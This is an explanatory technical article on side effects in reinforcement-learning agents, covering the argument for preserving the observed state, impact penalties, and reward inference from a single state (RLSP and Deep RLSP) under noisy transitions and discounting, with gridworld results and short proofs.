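# Preserving the state of the world and penalising side effects when outcomes are noisy and the future is discounted

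## The argument for preserving the world as it is

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the stated reward does not account for. The standard example is a robot that must cross a room with a vase in its path. Its designer rewards it only for reaching the far side. An intact vase and a broken one are worth the same, so the best plan goes through the vase whenever that saves a step. Even a robot that predicts the vase will break would choose this plan, because the fault is in the reward.

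*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out this example and explains why patching the reward by hand has limited use. A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list in advance everything that could be damaged. Banning all irreversible changes would be too broad, because some tasks require them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs even though this is as irreversible as breaking a vase.

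According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, for instance by replacing an agent's real tools with emulated ones and watching for risky actions. The theory of side effects and its terms come from reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act by maximising reward.

### The model

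The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward, a discount factor, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the vase room, a state records where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action.

A transition is noisy, or stochastic, when the current state and the action don't fully determine the next state. If a robot has a 5% chance of knocking over the vase each time it squeezes past, the vase survives ten passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. That leaves about a 40% chance that the vase gets broken, even though nobody wanted it to be.

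The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The room can still change during a no-op, since a draught can tip the vase over while the robot stands idle.

The planning discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the acting person or agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth γ¹⁰ now. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.904. With γ = 0.5, it is 1/1024, or about 0.001, so a reward of 1,000 in ten steps is worth slightly less than a reward of 1 now. Planners with a low γ are short-sighted in the sense that they can foresee later rewards but give them little weight.

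### The argument, premise by premise

By the time a robot arrives in a home or an office, people have been acting there for a while. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, drew the consequence that such an environment is already optimised for what people want. In their version of the example a woman called Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. But the vase is whole, and Alice has had every chance to break it. Spelled out, the reasoning from there to preservation goes like this:

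1. People have been acting in this environment, and they acted on their preferences.
2. The present state is, at least in part, a result of what they did.
3. Seeing the present state supports a reward under which that state was a likely result more than it supports a reward under which the state would be a surprise.
4. A reward for the present state itself makes that state likely, because anyone pursuing such a reward would bring the state about and stay in it.
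5. So an agent that knows little else about what people want should keep the present state, or pay a penalty for changing it.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history, and sometimes the history is obvious. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, imagine someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor is immediately careful, probably without having seen one before, because someone must have built it and wouldn't have gone to the trouble without caring about the result.

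Premise 3 is ordinary statistical inference. The likelihood of the observed state is the probability of seeing it if people had been acting on a given reward. Shah and colleagues write it as p(s₀ | θ), where s₀ is the observed state and θ stands for the numbers that determine the reward. Suppose Alice would leave the vase whole over a year with probability 0.95 if she cares about it and 0.2 if she does not. An observer who starts with even odds that she cares and finds the vase whole should then be about 83 per cent confident that she does. The observer learns nothing from the carpet, because Alice would have left it in the same condition whatever she thought of carpets.

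Premise 4 concerns the preservation reward, which is 1 in the observed state s₀ and 0 in every other state. It looks like the safest of the premises, because if actions have certain results and the planner is patient, it is hard to see how pursuing this reward could make s₀ unlikely. But premise 4 is a claim about probabilities, and a reward affects those only through a planner's actions. The planner may discount the future, and its actions may have uncertain results. A short-sighted planner can prefer a quick gamble on reaching s₀ to a slow route that is sure to get there. Whether premise 4 still holds under these conditions is a mathematical question that the intuition about vases doesn't settle.

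The step to 5 also needs further support. Premise 3 only compares rewards, and many different rewards can make the same state likely. A reward for whole vases fits the room about as well as a reward for this exact arrangement of the room, but only the second penalises moving a chair when someone wants it moved. The step therefore relies on a judgement about averages. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be "negative on average" because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. That seems right for careless changes, but it may not hold for chores, which are changes somebody asked for. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, accordingly conclude only that doing nothing will often, but not always, be one of the robot's better options.

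### Three proposals with different premises

Rewarding the observed state, inferring a reward from it, and penalising impact rely on different parts of the argument. They are easy to confuse because all three can make the robot go round the vase.

Rewarding the observed state applies premise 4 literally. Few people propose this in its pure form. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind the house-of-cards article, mentions it as the degenerate answer that an unrestricted search for a reward would probably return from a single state. The paper also tests a softer version, which rewards similarity to the features of the observed state and ignores how that state came about. Given one snapshot of a simulated cheetah running backwards, this rule led to an average score of 12,443, compared with 13,361 for a policy trained on the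 true reward and 5,730 for the paper's own inference method. On balancing a pendulum, it scored 6 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 303 for the inference method. Snapshots in the cheetah simulator include velocities, so a cheetah that stays similar to the snapshot keeps running, which helps explain the rule's high score there.

Inferring a reward from the state requires premises 1 to 3 but not premise 4. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, considers what Alice could have done before the robot arrived and looks for the reward that makes s₀ most likely. In practice the result often resembles preservation, because the inferred reward is very likely to rate s₀ highest, as Shah and colleagues note, and a robot that starts in s₀ then has a reason to choose no-ops. The two proposals lead to different behaviour when the state shows work in progress.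 In one test the robot found two apples in a basket that had started out empty. The algorithm inferred a reward for apples in baskets, so the robot kept picking apples, while a robot penalised for every departure from the observed features did nothing.

Designers can penalise impact without a theory of preferences. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set aside the question of what people value and asked only that a powerful system leave the world much as it would otherwise have been. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. The agent behaved conservatively and still did its job, even when those rewards were randomly generated. If a factory robot wrecks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward, correcting the reward afterwards does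 not bring the equipment back. Their reason for the penalty is therefore to keep options open, which has little to do with Alice's past.

Other defences of the same kind of penalty do rely on the preservation argument. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how to treat the environment. They say that a penalty on large changes is a "coarse approximation" of the environment part, because people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves. If premise 4 fails, then, some reasons for impact penalties are weakened, but the option-keeping reason is not. That reason has its own drawback, since a penalty that doesn't take preferences into account also falls on changes people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that buys coffee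 because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

### The general form of an impact penalty

Most proposals of this kind fit one formula. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward and s′ is the baseline, the state the formula compares with the current one. The baseline might be the starting state, or the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number. It might measure how much harder other states have become to reach, or how much the agent's ability to earn other rewards has changed. A baseline and a deviation measure together make an impact measure, and β sets its weight relative to the task reward.

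Suppose the robot can reach its goal in four steps by going through the vase or in six by going round it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and breaking the vase, on the second step, incurs a single penalty of β. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.961 − 0.980β and the long route 0.941, so any β above about 0.02 makes the robot go round. With γ = 0.5, the short route is worth 0.0625 − 0.25β and the long route 0.0156, so β has to exceed about 0.19. The penalty must be nearly ten times as large when γ = 0.5 because the two extra steps then reduce the discounted reward by three quarters. A robot making an omelette cannot avoid breaking eggs, and it will break them as long as the discounted reward for the omelette exceeds the discounted penalty.

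The formula can distinguish vases from eggs if the designer picks a suitable β, but this is harder than the example suggests. A designer might start with a penalty heavy enough that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent starts the task. Lindner and colleagues warn that with a fixed step size, this procedure can jump straight from a weight that produces inaction to one that permits harm. Armstrong and Levinstein also propose capping the task reward, so that no gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that is adjusted while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

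### Two meanings of "likely state"

The inference and the penalty both depend on how likely a state is, but they use different probabilities. Inference uses the probability of the state given what people want, p(s₀ | θ). It is based on what people did in the past, and it holds the state fixed while comparing possible rewards. Impact penalties often use the probability of a state if the agent does nothing, so the agent's inactivity is fixed and the state varies. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, for example, is the probability distribution over worlds given that nobody ever successfully turned the system on.

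In the vase room, an agent that acts on inferred preferences and an agent that compares the world with its own inaction both have reason to keep the vase whole. If nothing moves except the robot, the vase is certain to stay whole when the robot does nothing, and a whole vase is also what one would expect if Alice cares about it. The two agents would behave differently if the room were draughty and contained a house of cards. A standing house of cards is likely if somebody wanted it there and next to impossible otherwise, but it will probably fall by evening if the robot does nothing. The first agent would therefore shut the window, while the second would have no reason to.

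By contrast, dust on the vase is not evidence that Alice likes dust. It will settle if the robot does nothing, but it would have settled under nearly any preferences she might have had.

In a noisy, chaotic environment, one imagined course of events without the agent will differ wildly from the actual course, however carefully the agent behaves. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans therefore suggest a penalty that compares the probability of each state under the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline's actions, averaging over disturbances the agent did not cause. When they wrote, they knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

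### Three time scales

How far ahead people plan, how far ahead the agent plans, and when somebody observes the state are separate quantities. Each planner has its own discount γ, and Alice's need not match the robot's. Alice's γ affects which states come about before the robot arrives, and so what the robot can infer from them. The robot's γ affects what it does next, as in the choice between four steps and six.

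The time of observation has its own parameter, the observation discount g. After each step, the observation has probability g of being delayed by another step, so on average it comes after 1/(1 − g) steps, which is 2 when g = 0.5 and 100 when g = 0.99. Penalties based on reachability use another parameter, the reachability discount γ_r, which sets how much a state's reachability falls as the journey to it gets longer.

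These numbers look alike, and some models merge them. Shah and colleagues use no discount. They give Alice a planning horizon of T steps and have the robot arrive at the end of it, so T sets both how far ahead she looked and how long she had been acting. In real households, these two lengths don't match. Alice may give almost no weight to effects ten steps ahead, and the robot may still arrive a hundred steps later and find all of those effects.

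## Inferring preferences from one observed state

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the algorithm that uses a single T for both of these lengths, turns premises 1 to 3 of the preservation argument into a calculation. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Most such methods start from a record of what the person did, but RLSP uses only the one state the robot finds on arrival.

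Shah and colleagues make two assumptions that they call unrealistic. The first is that the robot knows all the transition probabilities. The second is that a designer has written a short list of features, f(s), that describe what might matter about a state, such as the number of broken vases or the number of apples in a basket. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(s), so learning what Alice wants means finding the weights θ.

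### How Alice chooses

Alice acts from time −T until the robot arrives at time 0. RLSP models her with a softmax policy, under which better actions are more probable but every action keeps some probability:

πₜ(a | s, θ) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), summing over next states s′

Vₜ(s) = ln Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a)), summing over actions a

Qₜ is the value of taking action a in state s at time t, which is the reward of the current state plus the average value of the states that might follow. Vₜ is the value of being in state s, and subtracting it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewards after time 0 are not counted. If one of two actions has a value 0.1 higher than the other, Alice takes it about 52 per cent of the time. A gap of 1 raises that to 73 per cent, and a gap of 5 to more than 99 per cent. The size of the reward weights therefore depends on both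 how much Alice cares and how reliably she acts on her preferences, and RLSP cannot separate the two.

This policy maximises Alice's reward plus a bonus for randomness in her actions, which is why the literature calls it the maximum causal entropy model. "Causal" means that when Alice acts, she knows only what has happened so far. A simpler formula assigns probabilities to whole paths according to their reward, but it holds only when the state and action fully determine the next state (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

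*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the softmax model of choice by assuming that a person settles for choices that are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this description, the softmax is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. This is a decent argument for using the softmax when nothing is known about a person's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow that pattern. Softmax errors are random and mostly minor, whereas a short-sighted person makes the same serious error repeatedly. RLSP gives Alice no planning discount, so if she ignored a slow leak and it ruined the floor, the algorithm would have to treat the ruined floor as a sign that she didn't much mind.

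### The likelihood and its gradient

The likelihood of the observed state is a sum over every past that ends in s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(start) · Π πₜ(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The product runs over the steps of one past, which contributes more if Alice would probably have chosen its actions and those actions would probably have led to its outcomes. Jeon and colleagues treat the observed state more simply, as if Alice had picked it from a list of all possible states according to the average reward of the paths leading there. Their formula omits the transition probabilities that RLSP's likelihood uses to account for accidents, so it treats a vase that broke by accident as one she chose to break.

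To find the best weights, RLSP uses gradient ascent: it computes how the logarithm of the likelihood changes with each weight, moves the weights a little in the direction of increase, and repeats. The gradient is

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) · Σ g(sₜ, aₜ)

g(sₜ, aₜ) = f(sₜ) + E[Fₜ₊₁(s′)] − Fₜ(sₜ)

where the outer sum runs over pasts and the inner one over the steps of each past. Fₜ(s) stands for the feature totals to expect between time t and the robot's arrival, if Alice is in state s and acts on the current weights. The first two terms of g are the totals to expect once she has chosen aₜ, and the last is what one would have expected before she chose. So g measures what the choice reveals. If she had only one action available, g is zero and the step teaches the robot nothing. In a small world, dynamic programming computes all this in sweeps through time, without listing the pasts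 one by one.

Maximising the likelihood alone can give absurd weights. Suppose Alice takes a single step, either onto the vase or around it, and θ is the weight on broken vases. The probability that the vase is still whole is 1/(1 + e^θ), which keeps rising as θ falls, so the best fit to a whole vase is an infinitely negative θ. Shah and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian prior that pulls the weights towards zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate in this example is about −0.40, a mild dislike of broken vases, which seems about right for evidence from one step.

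### Removing credit for luck

Under noisy transitions, the gradient contains a term that would otherwise vanish. Adding up g along one past and rearranging gives

Σ g(sₜ, aₜ) = observed features − features expected at the start + Σ (E[Fₜ₊₁(s′)] − Fₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁))

The last sum compares what Alice could expect from each action with what she could expect from the state she reached. When outcomes are deterministic, these are equal and the sum is zero. When outcomes are random, Alice chose without knowing which state would follow, and the sum removes the credit for a lucky outcome.

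The correction can change the sign of the gradient. Suppose Alice crosses the room once, either by a shortcut that breaks the vase half the time or by a longer route that never does. With the weight on broken vases at zero, the model gives each route probability ½, so the expected number of broken vases is 0.25. If she takes the shortcut and the vase survives, observed minus expected features is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which would lower the weight on broken vases, as though she had been careful. The correction adds 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, making the gradient +0.25. This raises the weight, because taking the shortcut was evidence that she did not mind breaking the vase.

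RLSP does not observe the route, so it weights each possible route by its probability. Given an unbroken vase, the long way has probability ⅔ and the shortcut ⅓, so the gradient is ⅔ × (−0.25) + ⅓ × 0.25, or about −0.083. Without the correction it would be −0.25, three times as strong as it should be.

The deep-learning version of the algorithm leaves out the correction. Lindner and Shah justify this by saying that the term takes a lot of computation and is zero in expectation. It is zero when averaged over everything that could have followed an action. In the example, it is +0.5 if the vase survives the shortcut and −0.5 if it does not. But the algorithm averages only over pasts that end in s₀, and the correction in the example then averages about 0.17. The omission probably did little harm in their experiments, since they describe their simulator as "almost deterministic". In a house where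 accidents are common, it could make the robot treat a chance outcome as an intended one.

### Five gridworlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, small worlds of square cells where a computer can enumerate every state. Each gridworld has a specified reward, which usually leaves out something Alice cares about. The robot plans with the inferred reward plus a multiple of the specified one. They compared RLSP with other methods, including a deviation penalty, which grows with the distance between the current features and those of s₀, and relative reachability, which penalises making states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. They tuned the trade-off for every method, so each appears near its best.

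| World | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| Toy train | Breaks the train | Avoids the train | Avoids the train |
| Apples | Picks none | Picks none | Harvests apples |
| Batteries, full reward given | Works if the penalty is small | Works if the penalty is small | Works |
| Batteries, train left out of reward | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Keeps the train running |
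| Far-away vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

A robot with the specified reward alone succeeded only in the batteries world with the full reward.

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot breaks it immediately under the deviation penalty, because a broken train stays where it was in s₀. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since no preference about position would help to explain s₀. In the batteries world, the train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery, and Alice has already used one of the two she had. Both penalties count picking up the remaining battery as damage, but RLSP infers that she wants the train running.

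The algorithm also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because the observed state barely distinguishes wanting the train to run from wanting to get rid of batteries. The mistake is harmless in this world. In the vase room, the algorithm made a similar error, giving a small positive weight to standing on carpet because most routes to Alice's door cross one. A single state provides little evidence, so some of the inferred preferences reflect coincidence.

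RLSP's failure with the far-away vase matters most for side effects. The vase is far from the path Alice would take to her own goal, so its survival is almost no evidence of her wishes, and RLSP gives broken vases a weight near zero. The robot then walks straight through the vase to reach its goal on the other side. Penalties don't have this problem because they don't depend on where Alice went. People often send robots to places they would rather not go themselves, so this situation could be common outside gridworlds. The table doesn't show how common it is, because Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to display the method's properties, including this flaw.

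### What the robot assumes about the past

In those tests RLSP was given the state Alice had started from. When Shah and colleagues replaced this with a uniform distribution over all states, most of the inferred preferences became weaker, because the vase might have been out of her way and the basket might already have held an apple or two. The robot still behaved well in the worlds where it had done so before, and the spurious preference for carpets shrank to almost nothing. The robot now avoided the far-away vase too, because the vase lies on Alice's shortest path from some of the possible starting points. This is the right behaviour, but the inference behind it is doubtful, because it credits Alice with avoiding a vase she may never have been near.

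The assumed T matters more. Shah and colleagues varied it while keeping the true length of Alice's past fixed. If the robot assumes too small a T, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too large a T, the effect depends on the kind of preference.

Overestimating T helps the robot avoid things it should not do. If Alice is indifferent to the vase and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it at each step, it will survive ten steps with probability 0.60 but a hundred steps with probability only 0.006. A robot that sees an intact vase will be far more confident that Alice was being careful if it believes she acted for a hundred steps rather than ten. When T is overestimated, the extra confidence is unjustified, but it makes the robot more likely to leave vases alone.

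Overestimating T reduces performance on tasks the robot should take up. If the robot assumes Alice had a hundred steps and collected only two apples, it will conclude that she can't have wanted apples much. In the batteries world, a hundred-step past implies that she left the train idle and put in the battery at the 98th step, which hardly any reward would explain. Performance in these cases fell towards what the specified reward achieves alone, so the robot lost the benefit of RLSP but did no worse than it would have without it. Shah and colleagues caution that this tolerance of a wrong T may not carry over from gridworlds to real life, where people make long plans and a robot sees only part of them.

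The model also assumes that Alice plans only up to the moment the robot arrives, and getting T right would not fix this. Her planning horizon shrinks as that moment approaches, until her last action takes account of nothing beyond s₀. Whatever she was in the middle of then looks finished, so if she is moving house and has boxes in the living room, the robot infers that she wants to keep them there. The team took the finite horizon from maximum causal entropy methods, where it suits complete demonstrations of a task, and recognised it as a mistake only when the work was nearly done. They did not redo everything with an infinite horizon because the results were already good enough.

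### Why the features have to come from somewhere else

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey covering economics and machine learning, calls the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour ill-posed because many reward parameters can produce the same behaviour. Even a full record of someone's behaviour therefore does not identify a unique reward, and a single observed state is compatible with still more rewards.

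If the designer supplies no features and lets every state have its own weight, one candidate is the preservation reward multiplied by a large number. Under this reward, the softmax Alice almost always heads for s₀ and stays there. If she can reach s₀ in time and nothing moves her out of it, the likelihood of s₀ is close to 1, and no other reward can do noticeably better. An unrestricted search will therefore tend to return this reward or something close to it. Noisy transitions can prevent Alice from reaching s₀ in time or staying there, but in the gridworlds she can mostly do both.

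Researchers call this answer degenerate because it only repeats the observation. It fits s₀ perfectly, but the robot can't learn from it which changes Alice would mind, since a smashed vase and a chair moved by a hand's width both get a reward of 0.

Features prevent this by giving the same reward to all states with the same feature values. If the only feature concerning furniture is the number of broken vases, then every arrangement of the chairs earns the same reward, and the robot can explain an unbroken vase only by a preference about vases. But the designer has then already decided that vases might matter and chairs do not, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn. Better learning may not solve this problem. Lindner and Shah considered having a neural network learn features and reward together from the likelihood, but rejected the idea because one state carries too little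 information to determine which features are relevant. They learned the features separately, from data about the environment.

How a feature is defined can also matter. In the vase room, an agent following Lindner and Shah's simple rule of rewarding similarity to the features of s₀ broke the vase. The feature counted broken vases, and because s₀ has none, the rule gave it no weight. The rule would probably have worked if the feature had counted whole vases. RLSP handles the original feature because it can infer a negative weight.

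### From gridworlds to simulated robots

Summing over all possible pasts is hopeless for a robot with continuous joints and speeds. Deep RLSP, the version by Lindner and Shah, samples pasts by running time backwards from s₀. One neural network guesses which action came just before a state, and another guesses the state in which that action took place. A third turns each state into 30 numbers, which serve as the features. Each update then has three steps:

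1. Simulate backwards from s₀ to get pasts that could have produced it.
2. From the point where those pasts begin, simulate forwards with the policy for the current weights.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward runs, and lower those that are more common in the forward runs.

If the current weights favour breaking the vase, it breaks in the forward runs but cannot break in the backward runs, which have to end with it whole. The update shifts the weights against broken vases until the two sets of runs match.

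With hand-made features, Deep RLSP behaved like the exact algorithm in all five gridworlds. Its results on simulated robots were more mixed. For a cheetah running forwards, it scored an average of 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 13,236. The similarity rule scored 6,466 from one snapshot and 6,245 from ten, so working out the history helped little or not at all with running. On the pendulum, Deep RLSP averaged 303 out of 1,000 with a standard error of 299 over three runs, as would happen if one run balanced the pendulum and two dropped it.

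Deep RLSP did better on a skill for which nobody had written a reward. Given one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance too, with some falls, while the similarity rule produced nothing like it. Lindner and Shah therefore judged the results by watching videos. Balancing is a better test of the idea than running, because a cheetah is rarely on one leg unless it has been actively balancing.

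The backward simulations covered at most ten steps because errors in the learned models compound, and results were worse when Lindner and Shah extended them to thirty. They also tried training a new policy much harder on the inferred rewards for jumping and balancing, but it did worse than the roughly trained policy the algorithm had produced. The cheetah jumped erratically, or fell over and did forward flips. The inferred rewards favoured roughly the right behaviour but led to worse results when optimised strongly, which is a reason to use such a reward as evidence about what someone wants rather than as the robot's whole objective.

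### Later work

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, address both time assumptions. They describe RLSP as highly sensitive to T, a harsher assessment than its inventors gave, and replace the fixed T with a sum over pasts of every length. They also assume the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point on the way to the goal, so the person need not have reached it. Their sampling method adapts a computer graphics technique that traces light backwards from the camera. It needs about ten samples per goal, while an earlier method needed over 300,000.

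In one test, someone was spelling a word with letter blocks when a fire alarm interrupted them, and the algorithm had to infer the word and which blocks they had touched. Its answers correlated strongly with those of 200 human participants across the test worlds, so people seem to draw this kind of inference from a single scene in roughly the way the algorithm does. But the model allows the person only one goal state with positive reward, chosen from a list, so it can infer which gem someone is walking towards but cannot represent that they would rather not break a vase on the way.

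Other recent work relaxes different assumptions, usually by collecting more evidence than a single state. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples where the reward is known, so it doesn't need to assume a softmax model of behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does not assume that the person already knows how to get what they want, but it requires a record of their actions. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a household agent sees what the user did earlier, puts a preference into words, such as "wash fruit before eating", and then plans with it.

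*Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) has the starting point closest to RLSP's. It reconstructs people's recent actions from the physical traces they left in a scene. A system like this might one day supply the backward step, which Lindner and Shah found hard to train. A robot would still need a model of choice and a set of features to infer people's preferences from those actions.

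## When rewarding a state also makes it the likeliest state

Premise 4 of the preservation argument claims that rewarding the observed state makes that state likely. An observer who compares rewards would find it more useful to know that no other reward makes the state more likely. This stronger claim is true for people who plan perfectly, under any one of three conditions. The proofs below are short derivations from standard MDP theory, not published theorems about preservation, though parts of them have published counterparts.

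From here on, s without a subscript is the observed state, and Sₜ is the state after people have acted for t steps.

### Discounted occupancy

All three proofs use the discounted occupancy of a state, which is the share of time a person spends there when each step of delay shrinks the weight of a visit by γ:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(Sₜ = s), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, works out an example with a machine that is either good or worn. The owner keeps a good machine, which wears out with probability ½ each period, and replaces a worn one with one that is certain to be good next period. If the machine starts out good and γ = 0.9, the good state has a discounted occupancy of 0.690, while its long-run share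 of time is 0.667. The discounted occupancy is higher because discounting gives more weight to the early periods, when the machine is more likely to be good. With γ = 0.5 it would be 0.8.

Under the preservation reward, the expected reward at time t is P(Sₜ = s). A policy's value V is the discounted sum of these probabilities, so (1 − γ)V = d(s) for every policy.

### When the observer arrives on the planner's schedule

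Suppose the observer's random arrival time follows the observation discount g, whatever is happening in the world, and can also fall before the first step. The observation then comes after exactly t steps with probability (1 − g)gᵗ, and

P(observer sees s) = Σ (1 − g) · gᵗ · P(Sₜ = s)

If g = γ, the right-hand side is d(s), which equals (1 − γ)V. The policy with the highest value under the preservation reward therefore also gives the observer the best chance of seeing s. Another reward can only change which policy Alice follows, so it cannot make s more likely, though it may make s equally likely.

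The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the result holds however noisy the world is. It also holds for policies that use memory or randomness. Alice needs neither, because for any policy and starting point, some memoryless policy has the same discounted occupancies, as the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* show. Jamieson teaches the related theorem that a fixed rule looking only at the current state is good enough.

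An average wait of 1/(1 − γ) steps assumes that the observer never arrives before the first step. Under this convention, the sum loses its t = 0 term and the other terms are multiplied by 1/γ. The same policy is still best, because no policy can change the starting state.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proved nearly the same identity, but their purpose was to let agents learn to reach goals without anyone having to define a distance to the goal. Their reward is (1 − γ) times the probability of reaching the goal on the next step, and they showed that its value is the goal's discounted occupancy. One can sample from the discounted occupancy distribution by drawing a random number of steps and recording the agent's state after that many steps, as the observer in the proof does.

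The idea that a discount is a random stopping time is much older. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) traces it to Lloyd Shapley, who read discounted games as games that may stop at any step. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give the example of a machine that earns a dollar a day and breaks down each night with probability p, so its owner should discount by 1 − p. The owner collects every dollar up to the breakdown, but the observer looks only once, at the end, which is where the factor of 1 − γ comes from.

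So a person with γ = 0.5 plans as if there were an even chance at every step that someone would walk in to look. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies this interpretation of discounting to the problem of hitting a target, and finds that discounting favours policies that hit it sooner.

### When people can keep the state for certain

Now suppose that people start in s and have an action that keeps them there with certainty. Staying gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum because no step gives more than 1. Any policy that might leave s loses some discounted reward, so for every γ between 0 and 1, all optimal policies stay. The observer therefore sees s with probability 1, regardless of how many steps pass before the observation.

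In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call a state a 1-cycle if at least one action is certain to keep the world in it. Everything else can be random. The unbroken vase in a still room is a 1-cycle, but the house of cards in a draughty room isn't, because a draught could knock it down whatever the agent does. Whether a state qualifies also depends on what the designer includes in it, since no action can keep a state that includes the time on the kitchen clock.

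If each action has only one possible result, premise 4 holds even when people start outside s and discount the future heavily. With a reward of 1 in s, the best policy takes the shortest route there and then stays. No other policy could put people in s at a moment when this one doesn't, so again the time of observation doesn't matter.

Rawat's machine shows how little the result may help someone trying to learn what the owner wants. Replacing a good machine gives another good machine, so "good" is a state the owner can keep for certain. Someone who wanted only to have a good machine would replace even a good one every period, and an inspector would always find a good machine. The actual owner also cares about money. In that case, an inspector who arrives with g = 0.9 finds a good machine with probability 0.69, or 0.95 if a cautious crew replaces the machine at nine inspections in ten. An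 inspector who went by likelihood alone would conclude that the owner cares only about having a good machine. That conclusion is absurd even though the theorem is correct, which is why inferring what the owner wants depends so heavily on a prior or a list of features.

### When people are patient enough

The last condition concerns γ close to 1. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. For each of them, (1 − γ)V is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of γ. The set of best policies therefore stops changing once γ is above some threshold below 1. A policy that is optimal for all γ above such a threshold is called Blackwell-optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) explains that every finite MDP has at least one.

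As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ)V approaches the policy's long-run average reward. For the preservation reward, this is the long-run share of time spent in s, so a policy that remains optimal as γ approaches 1 must have the largest share. If the observer arrives at a random moment in a long enough period, that share is also the likelihood of s. The moment must be random. A lamp that switches on and off at alternate steps is on half the time in the long run, but an observer who always arrives after exactly 1,000 steps will find it either always on or always off.

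In an example from the textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems*, the decision maker can collect 5 at every stage for ever, or take 10 once and receive 2 at every stage after that. Collecting 5 is worth 5/(1 − γ), and taking the 10 is worth 10 + 2γ/(1 − γ). The first is larger when γ is above 5/8, so even moderate patience is enough here. In other worlds the threshold can be extremely close to 1, and a person's γ need not exceed it. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), a computer with finite precision can also fail to distinguish Blackwell-optimal policies from others that only match their long-run average if γ is too close to 1.

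The threshold also means that g need not equal γ. If g and γ are both above the threshold, the same policies are best for either value, so the preservation reward makes s as likely as it can be even if γ = 0.99 and g = 0.9999.

### What it takes for the link to fail

Noise and discounting do not by themselves stop people who are rewarded for s from maximising its likelihood. People who plan with γ = 0.1 in a very noisy world still do so if the observation discount is also 0.1. They can fail only if the two discounts differ and they cannot be sure of reaching s or of keeping it.

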